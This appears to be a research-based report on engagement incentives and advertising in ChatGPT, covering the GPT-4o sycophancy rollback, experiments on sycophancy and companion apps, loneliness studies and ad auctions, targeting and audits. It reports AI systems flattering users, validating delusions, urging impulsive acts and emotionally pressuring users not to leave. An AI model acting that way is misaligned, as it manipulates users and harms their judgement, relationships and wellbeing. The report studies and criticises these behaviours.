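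OpenAI was also already training on users' preferences. ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes how the company used these choices. In passages that ziyunli quotes on a personal website, people involved in the training say that staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on it showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked them, so engineers kept using the method for later updates, despite warnings from some employees that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

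The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment is that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company has not published a test that adds or removes the changes one at a time. Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

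OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update. They gave the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI confirms that it looks at ratings, choices between answers and usage patterns in its A/B tests. User approval therefore influenced both the training of the update and the choice of version, and usage figures also influenced that choice.

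Most of the company's other tests also looked good, but no test that could block a release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though according to OpenAI they did not explicitly identify sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and that it had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers released the update because of the positive results from users.

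OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. The company later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the process took about a day.

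*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, described the restored version as more balanced. That version, a March update known as GG, was more balanced than HH but also had problems. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

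After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model;
- let some users volunteer to test updates early;
- give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An attached memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to four employees who had access to the company's Slack. Altman's "code red" memo in December also referred to the kind of user signals used in LUPO,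 according to the *Journal*.

### The promise about time spent

Between the April rollback and the first advertisements, OpenAI made its position on engagement more definite. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, said that the company cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) made a more categorical promise not to optimise for time spent. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged this promise harder to keep than those about answer independence and users' data.

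The August statement also says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. The company can do this and still keep its promise about time. If someone goes from three ten-minute conversations a week to five eight-minute ones, each conversation is shorter, but weekly use rises from 30 minutes to 40, and an advertisement could appear in two more conversations. In Chai's experiment, the version that doubled the retention gain barely lengthened conversations.

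Outsiders can see the break reminders and test each new model for flattery, but they cannot see the weights of the reward signals, the figures used to decide an A/B test or the goals that managers set for their teams. ChatGPT's answers give only indirect evidence of these. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025, in which some users thought that ChatGPT ended its answers with offers of further help to increase engagement. That may be true, but such offers can also be useful, and their wording does not show why the model learned to make them.

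Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's internal targets comes from employees who spoke to reporters. Besides the 5% goal, the company aimed for one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but missed that target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Neither target proves that OpenAI trained its models for engagement, because a faster or more accurate assistant would also attract users.

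Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, worked at OpenAI for two years on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing ads (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In a *New York Times* essay reprinted by DT Next, she writes that OpenAI reportedly already optimises for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. She cites earlier reporting for the first claim and presents the second as an inference, so her essay adds an informed opinion but little new evidence.

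OpenAI could make its promise easier to check by letting an auditor see the criteria for its release decisions. Instead, it has published its own summaries. In March 2026, OpenAI said that ads had not affected "consumer trust metrics", which it defines and measures itself. Trust would also be a weak test of the promise, since people may well trust an assistant that flatters them.

### Sycophancy without a profit motive

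Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on people's immediate preferences. Raters can say at once which of two answers they prefer, but nobody can tell for months whether advice about a marriage or a career was good. Developers therefore train on the quick judgement, and the model learns to agree and reassure. A developer with no commercial interest, such as a charity or public agency, would face the same shortage of information about long-term results and could also produce a sycophantic assistant.

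The GPT-4o episode partly supports this argument. The sycophancy appeared more than nine months before ChatGPT carried its first advertisement, so advertising revenue cannot have been the direct cause. But OpenAI was already selling subscriptions and trying to justify its valuation to investors, so the pursuit of revenue could still have contributed.

Anderson and colleagues say that retention goals and usage-based pricing reinforce the problem. In the business plan example, the flattering answer gets a high approval score because people like praise, but the developer chooses how much weight that score carries. A charity could reduce the weight from 0.6 to 0.4 and lose no income if fewer people came back, whereas a company that depends on renewals or ad views would. The same applies to release decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release a version that brought more people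 back each day despite its testers' doubts, and holding it back would have meant giving up the extra use.

Commercial pressure can also work against sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days because its flattery annoyed and embarrassed users. This protection depends on users noticing and objecting, and they would not have done so with the model that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate only 2% of its users. Some people also want the flattery. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, users who preferred its warmth protested. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026), so OpenAI had little usage to lose.

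## What engagement-seeking behaviour does to users

Some people valued GPT-4o's warmth enough to protest its retirement, but people can like an assistant that serves them badly. Researchers have tried to measure the effects on users directly, in experiments lasting from a few minutes to a month and in year-long surveys. Flattery clearly changes how people judge their own conduct immediately after a conversation. Its longer-term effects on relationships look small so far, and researchers still don't know whether heavy use makes people lonelier.

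### Advice about a quarrel

When people describe something they have done, AI models take their side 49% more often than other people would, according to a study of 11 models by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reported 50%.

The 49% appears to be an average of three results. The models endorsed users' actions 48% more than human advisers did on 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. They also endorsed 51% of 2,000 actions from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 47% of 6,560 potentially harmful actions, some of them dishonest or illegal. The researchers chose Reddit posts for which the human endorsement rate was zero, so the 49% can't be an ordinary relative increase. They also excluded answers that took no clear side, which left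 a median of only 885 answers per model on the requests for advice. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read an AI answer that either defended or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table compares people who received flattering answers with those who received critical ones. The percentages are relative differences in average ratings.

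| Outcome | Imagined dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Wish to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

For people's own conflicts, the first two rows correspond to a rise of 1.04 points and a fall of 0.49 points on seven-point scales. In the imagined dilemmas, participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a critical answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

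It is unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery. Cheng and colleagues told the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most good advisers would be. If flattery raised people's confidence by 0.3 points and criticism lowered it by 0.7, the result would be almost the same as if flattery had raised it by a full point and criticism had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often read "neutral" answers as approval.

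The experiment on real conflicts also can't show whether people's judgement got worse, because nobody established who was at fault. Someone who decides not to apologise may be better off if they weren't at fault. The imagined dilemmas are more informative here because Reddit readers had blamed the person in each one.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral comparison. Their neutral version of GPT-4o presented several perspectives, and a second step removed any remaining praise or validation from its answers. The longest of their five studies followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Three groups each held 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version, and a fourth group used no AI. The researchers chose topics in which the user had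 done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, so a typical member of the sycophantic group was about as satisfied as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

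Ibrahim and colleagues think the comparison with the AI made human company less satisfying. Participants in the neutral-AI group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic-AI group, the gap was 0.13 points. This group also had a weaker preference than the neutral group for friends and family over the AI for personal advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

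Several other possible harms did not appear. The sycophantic group was no less humble about its own opinions than the neutral group, felt no less understood by other people and did not differ in emotional well-being. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. Criticism may therefore account for part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two experiments measured different things.

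Participants also found the sycophantic conversations more helpful and felt better after them. Feeling better for an evening is a benefit, and may be a considerable one for someone with nobody to talk to. But none of the measures that Ibrahim and colleagues report showed the benefit carrying over into the rest of participants' lives. The drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory result and could grow or disappear over a longer period.

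The last of the five studies shows why a company might keep the flattery anyway. In it, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, which were unlabelled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

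### Labels that warn of flattery

Telling people that an answer comes from an AI does little to protect them from flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, 801 people read the same answers, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants trusted the answers less when they believed an AI had written them, but flattery affected their judgement just as much.

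More explicit warnings have a similar limitation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth read in addition that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

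The simple AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels lowered trust in the model's integrity by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and the wish to use it again by 0.15 and 0.11. Neither label reliably made people less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. A company that added either stronger label would therefore risk losing return visits, while its users would act on the flattery much as before.

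But the paper's title is slightly too definite. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. The stronger labels lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09, with margins of error extending to about 0.20, so a small but useful effect remains possible. The results do rule out a useful effect of the strongest label on willingness to repair the relationship.

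Changing the model may help more than warning people about it. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model identify the other people affected by a conflict and judge whether each of them would find an answer acceptable. They then trained the model to prefer answers that everyone involved could accept. Its endorsement of plans to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. When Reddit readers had judged someone to be in the wrong, the model sided with that person in 34.1% of cases, down from 75.0%. The researchers tested the method on small open models, but it needs no stronger model or human ratings, so a large developer could try it. The developer would have to accept that many users may prefer the version that agrees with them.

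### Apps that resist a goodbye

Flattery can raise engagement as a side effect of pleasing people, but some companion apps produce messages that keep users talking without pleasing them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps in which people chat with artificial friends or partners. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers looked for replies that put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

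| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers' overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its owners. They suggest that the difference between Flourish and the other apps reflects the effect of an app's purpose on its behaviour. That is plausible, but one wellness app is little evidence, and the other five apps' rates do not clearly follow their sources of income. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, and they had the two highest rates and the lowest of the five. The audit also recorded only what the companions wrote, so it does not show why they wrote it. Companies may have designed these replies, or their models may have picked up clinginess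 from fiction and from users' reactions.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies at random. An "End Conversation" button was visible from then on. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply, with the neutral one worded slightly differently, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent them.

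| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

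The researchers describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but the baseline was very low because most people who received a neutral farewell just left. The increase amounts to 82 extra seconds. Losing that much time once does little harm, but if an app did the same every evening, each user would lose about eight hours a year.

These experiments are good evidence that a company can raise engagement without making users better off. The researchers assigned the replies at random. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and some were curious while others were angry. Of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many replied only to be polite.

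Hinting at something left unsaid kept people in the conversation longest, and it was one of the few replies that did not measurably increase their intention to quit. Begging users to stay or pretending to restrain them annoyed them enough that a company might lose customers. Users' reactions therefore discourage the crudest tactics but not necessarily the most effective ones. De Freitas and colleagues did not test general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, whose offers of further help are much milder.

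### A month with a warmer assistant

General-purpose assistants also provide companionship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that a third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through products such as ChatGPT. They then randomly assigned these people to different versions of an AI and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions, made by adjusting the internal workings of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

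After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, so a developer who relied on the first ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth. People rated the warmer and colder versions about equally helpful throughout.

However, attachment grew while enjoyment declined. People with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points out of 100. This sadness increased over the month, most of all in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Their sense of being understood by the AI fell over the same period. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits that people keep wanting after they have stopped enjoying them as much. The direction of the results fits that comparison, but mild sadness at the end of a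 month-long study is much less serious than addiction.

Four weeks of conversations produced no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. People found moderately warm versions the most appealing and became most attached to them, so a company that wanted appeal or attachment would have a reason to make its assistant only moderately warm.

Other studies have found that chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least briefly. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which included a week of daily 15-minute conversations with an AI companion, and attribute the relief to feeling heard. But a person may help more. Li and colleagues (2026) compared a highly supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human peer, and beSpacific reported the result as *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For someone who would otherwise talk to nobody,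 though, the relevant comparison is between the chatbot and no company.

### Whether heavy use causes loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials on this question, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Four of the paper's 11 authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

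People who chatted for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so the trial does not show that the extra time caused these differences. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user less than 28, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

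Heavy users could have become lonelier during the trial even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. For example, a participant whose relationship ends in the second week might become lonelier and spend 20 minutes a day with ChatGPT instead of five. Enough cases like this would produce the pattern in the data, and adjusting for participants' loneliness at the start would not remove it.

The randomized part of the trial gives less reason for concern. According to the March 2025 text, people who used either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time, although this advantage faded with heavier use. The Media Lab published another version of the abstract, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The engaging voice increased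 use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, but neither version reports that it left people worse off on average.

Loneliness fell slightly across the trial. ChatGPT may have helped, but every group used it, so the researchers could not separate its effect from those of holidays or the change of season.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the most serious cases. *Characterizing the spiral*, a study by Moore and colleagues of chat logs involving delusions, found that conversations tended to continue when the chatbot endorsed the user's beliefs. The endorsement may have kept people talking, but people with strong delusions may also write more and so receive more endorsements.

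Repeated surveys of the same people can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to rise first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia for a year. When people's use of chatbots for company increased, they later tended to report more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

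Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at first tended to continue, and later used it more for companionship. Those who were most involved with chatbots at the second survey had lower well-being, even after controlling for their well-being a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between involvement and lower well-being.

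This is consistent with chatbots replacing friends. But the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all in the second survey, so they could not distinguish a user who had drifted away from friends because of the chatbot from one who had moved to a new city and turned to it for company. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and 108 of those who did had stopped using Character.AI.

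## How advertisements are placed beside answers

An ad below a ChatGPT answer, unlike flattery, doesn't have to change what the assistant writes. But OpenAI's advertising system has to analyse the conversation to choose the ad, and the answer can affect which products seem relevant.

Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues recorded thousands of these ads for *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (August 2026). In one case, the question "How can I build muscle?" did not mention food, but ChatGPT's answer discussed protein, and the ad below it offered high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company. Zhang, Fei and Xiao (2026) report in *CHO-Bench* that HelloFresh's ads also appeared with questions about recipes, cooking and nutrition.

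### From purchase to screen

An advertiser such as HelloFresh starts in Ads Manager, OpenAI's online tool for buying ads. The company enters a title of up to 50 characters, a description of up to 100, an image and a link. It can also write context hints, which describe in ordinary language what it offers, who might want it and when. A hint for the HelloFresh ad might be "people choosing meals after strength training". Users see the ad but not the hints.

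Hints guide the matching but do not guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers. Zhang and colleagues tested hints on their own ranking systems, not OpenAI's. In lists of about ten competing ads, adding hints moved an ad up by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places, depending on the set of ads. An advertiser may therefore reach more people by describing their circumstances well in its hints, even if its product is no better than a competitor's.

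OpenAI reviews the advertiser, the ad and the page it links to before the ad can run. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, automated systems do most of this work and refer some cases to human reviewers. The company rejects ads for gambling, alcohol, dating apps and political causes, among others. Since September it has also reserved the right to decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position, which could exclude ads for rival assistants.

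The advertiser sets the most it will pay for a click, and OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5. Eligible ads compete in a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". OpenAI's guide does not include the formula, but auctions of this kind usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. The winner pays just enough to match the runner-up.

Suppose a meal-kit company bids $3 with a relevance score of 0.8, and a running-shoe shop bids $4 with a score of 0.5. Multiplying each bid by its score gives 2.4 and 2.0, so the meal-kit company wins and pays $2.50 a click (2.0 divided by 0.8). If the shop raised its bid to $5, its total would be 2.5 and the less relevant ad would win. A phone company with a relevance score of 0.2 would have to bid more than $12 to beat the meal-kit company. But if nobody else wanted the space, the phone company could win with a low bid unless OpenAI required a minimum level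 of relevance.

In February 2026, OpenAI told users that it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat. But the advertisers' guide says that the system also considers expected "outcomes", and the auction takes bids into account.

Advertisers may be paying too much for now. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google's ads, while one known advertiser paid $1.72. One account is weak evidence about the whole market. If the gap is common, OpenAI will have to lower its prices or make clicks more valuable, perhaps by using more information about its users or making the ads more persuasive.

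Before an approved ad appears, OpenAI checks whether the conversation is suitable. It excludes topics such as hate speech, fraud and graphic violence, mainly to protect advertisers. To protect users, it also excludes sensitive contexts such as grief, loneliness, unstable housing, serious financial hardship and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. In April 2026, the company stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, although it still blocks ads in the conversations it considers sensitive.

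The system can only use what the user reveals. A user who writes that they have lost their job and can't pay the rent should see no ads, but if they only ask for cheap dinners for four, they may see an ad for meal kits. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. OpenAI acknowledges in its policy that no review system is perfect but gives no error rates there.

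If the conversation passes the check, the ad appears below the answer, labeled as sponsored, with the advertiser's name and logo. OpenAI is also testing a multi-image format that appears while ChatGPT generates a picture. Adthena's *ChatGPT ads are live* (2026) describes a menu on each ad that lets users hide it, see who paid for it and why it appeared, or ask ChatGPT about the product.

### What happens to the data

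In the test it announced in February, OpenAI matched ads to the current topic, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. Users can delete their advertising data. Even with personalisation turned off, ads can match the current conversation. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a narrower system, which uses the current chat, approximate location and device type, and asks users before personalising ads. OpenAI's practice may have differed between countries or changed over time.

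Advertisers receive totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions (purchases or other actions they want from users), but they do not see the conversations in which their ads appeared. A click can still reveal something about the user, because advertisers can add a tracking code to the link. Suppose a shop writes one set of hints about first-time parents and gives those ads their own code. When someone arrives through that link and buys a pram, the shop can connect a name and address with a probable topic of conversation, even though OpenAI has kept its promise not to share the chat. The shop cannot be certain of the topic, because OpenAI matches hints to conversations loosely.

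Advertisers can also upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs to OpenAI, which then checks whether they belong to ChatGPT users. Advertisers can then target those people with ads or exclude them. The technology news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT in October 2026 to test the system, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) summarises the results.

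404 Media reported that a list needs more than 25,000 entries before an advertiser can use it to include people in an ad's audience. OpenAI's spokesperson described a stricter rule, under which at least 25,000 people on the list must match users. If half the people on a list used ChatGPT, that rule would require 50,000 entries. OpenAI says that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours and that advertisers cannot see which people matched.

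Separately, OpenAI shares limited data to advertise its own products on other companies' sites. It told users this in an email dated 30 April 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. The company had turned on marketing cookies by default for free users. *Wired* found the setting on for two free accounts but not for paying users. Users can turn it off under "Marketing Privacy" in the settings.

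The identifiers OpenAI sends to these marketing partners include cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers. Hashing turns an email address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. But a social network that already has someone's email address can produce the same string and recognise the person, which makes the data useful for advertising. OpenAI says it does not share conversations or uploaded files with these partners.

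Meta uses people's interactions with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise posts and ads on services such as Facebook and Instagram, under a policy it announced in October 2025 to take effect on 16 December. Someone who discusses hiking with the assistant may see an ad for boots on Instagram a week later and never connect the two. A ChatGPT user who sees a meal-kit ad below an answer about protein can more easily guess why it is there.

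Using chats to target ads can raise privacy concerns even if the company never shows them to advertisers. In a letter to Altman on 22 January 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) objected to any use of intimate conversations for targeted advertising. A person may not want a conversation about money or family to determine which ads they see.

### How often ads appear

Estimates of how often ChatGPT shows ads range from about 3% to 77%, mostly because researchers and marketing companies count different conversations. One of the largest counts comes from SE Ranking, which sells a tool for tracking ads in ChatGPT. On 23 July 2026, the company submitted 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States and found ads below 25.94% of the answers (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). The table compares this result with the audit by Lurie and colleagues and with figures from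 Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* and Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026).

| Source | Date | What it counted | Share with an ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Published August 2026 | Conversations held by simulated users | About 3% |
| Evertune | Mid-2026 | Answers to 12 categories of prompts | About 12.5% |
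| Deda | July 2026 | Answers to commercial prompts | 25.94% |
| Southern | September 2026 | US desktop users' chats about video games | 47% |
| Seer Interactive | Summer 2026 | Answers tracked for the agency's clients | 77% |

None of these figures is the rate for a typical user. SE Ranking chose prompts with a commercial purpose, and Seer tracks questions that matter to companies with marketing budgets. Ads also became more common during the year, and Seer's figure roughly doubled from 38% in the weeks after 9 June. The same prompt can produce an ad in one session and none in the next, so a single count misses some prompts that can trigger ads.

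SE Ranking also tested whether the ads were relevant to the prompts. It used a model to measure how close in meaning each ad was to its prompt, then compared this with random pairings of ads and prompts. By this measure, 14.35% of ads were no closer to their own prompt than to a random one. The share was 2.6% for prompts about pets and 54.2% for prompts about news and politics. In one news and politics example, someone looking for a newspaper subscription saw an ad for a Texas electricity supplier.

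OpenAI's rules may explain some of the mismatches between ads and questions. When SE Ranking asked ChatGPT for the best dating apps for a serious relationship, the ad was for Quince, which sells clothes and jewellery. OpenAI does not allow dating apps to advertise in ChatGPT, so the companies with the most relevant products could not compete for the space. For ordinary users, an ad that seems unrelated to a question may also be based on an earlier chat or an advertiser's customer list.

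A well-matched ad is more likely than a badly matched one to help someone find a product they need, but it is also more likely to persuade them to buy something they will regret. Badly matched ads are usually just a nuisance. The mismatch rate is therefore a clearer measure of how well OpenAI's system works for advertisers than of whether it serves users.

### Who sees the ads

Lurie and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT shows more ads to some groups than to others. They ran a sock-puppet audit, which uses simulated accounts to see what a system shows different kinds of users. Their 91 accounts represented people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. They used 335 prompts in 127,801 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one ad for every 35 conversations.

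Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% with each additional $1,000 of median household income (odds ratio 0.98). The odds are the chance of seeing an ad divided by the chance of not seeing one.

A 2% drop in the odds of seeing an ad for each additional $1,000 of median income adds up across the range of American incomes. If accounts from a neighbourhood with a median income of $50,000 see ads in 2.8% of conversations, the audit's overall average, their odds are 0.028/0.972, or 0.029. For a neighbourhood with a median income of $60,000, multiplying those odds by 0.98 ten times gives 0.0237, or a chance of 2.3%.

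| Median household income | Odds of an ad | Conversations with an ad, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.0290 | 28 |
| $60,000 | 0.0237 | 23 |
| $100,000 | 0.0106 | 10 |

The last row is approximate because a ratio reported as 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985 before rounding, which would give between 8 and 13 conversations. The calculation also assumes that each extra $1,000 has the same effect at every income.

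The audit does not show why the difference arose, or that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. OpenAI's system may have predicted that people in some places would click more, or advertisers may have targeted particular areas. Neighbourhoods also differ in ways other than income, such as which companies do business there. The gap may be wider among real users, because wealthier people can more easily afford the $20 Plus plan, which has no ads.

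Although there are many conversations, the comparison between neighbourhoods depends on only 91 accounts. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between race and ads, but warn that their sample was too small for firm conclusions about race.

Simulated accounts also lack the years of chats and purchases that real people have, so they may receive different ads. They have no money to lose and no needs that a product could meet, so the audit cannot show whether people in poorer neighbourhoods benefit from seeing more ads or lose money because of them.

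### Whether answers stay independent

OpenAI promises to keep answers independent of advertising, and says on its help page that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the responses. Lurie and colleagues found that the ads were clearly separated from the answer text. In SE Ranking's data, the answer cited the advertiser's website in only 3.63% of cases and mentioned its brand in 4.44%.

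These low figures are consistent with the promise but do not show whether it was kept, because SE Ranking did not measure how often the same brands would have appeared without ads. Suppose ChatGPT mentions a meal-kit company in 4% of relevant answers while the company is advertising. If the figure would also be 4% without ads, the ads have made no difference. If it would be 1%, the ads have helped the company. If it would be 10%, the assistant mentions the advertiser less than it should, which is the bias that Brin and Page's airline example suggests.

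Separate systems for ads and answers can stop an advertiser from changing a particular answer, but advertising revenue could still affect how the company develops the model. Ads Manager can already collect information from an advertiser's website to draft an ad. If a company also trained its model on this material, the training data would contain more about advertisers' products than about their competitors', and the assistant might recommend the advertisers' products more often. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this.

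Advertising revenue could also lead a company to focus on improving answers to shopping questions. Even if every answer were honest, people would get worse help with problems that nobody advertises a solution to, such as a dispute with a landlord.

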